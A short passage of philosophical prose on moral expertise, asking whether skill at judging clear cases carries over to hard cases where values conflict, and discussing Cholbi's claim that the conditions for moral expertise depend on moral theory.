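Moral judgement is in a slightly better position. Someone who is good at noticing cruelty in clear cases may use the same skill in hard ones, and we can sometimes see this in the reasons she gives. But a hard case is often hard because two things that matter conflict, such as saving more lives and not killing an innocent person. Clear cases show that she cares about both, but not whether she weighs them correctly. Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. That seems right for such conflicts, though we don't need a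 complete theory to distrust an adviser who has the facts wrong or who profits from his answer.
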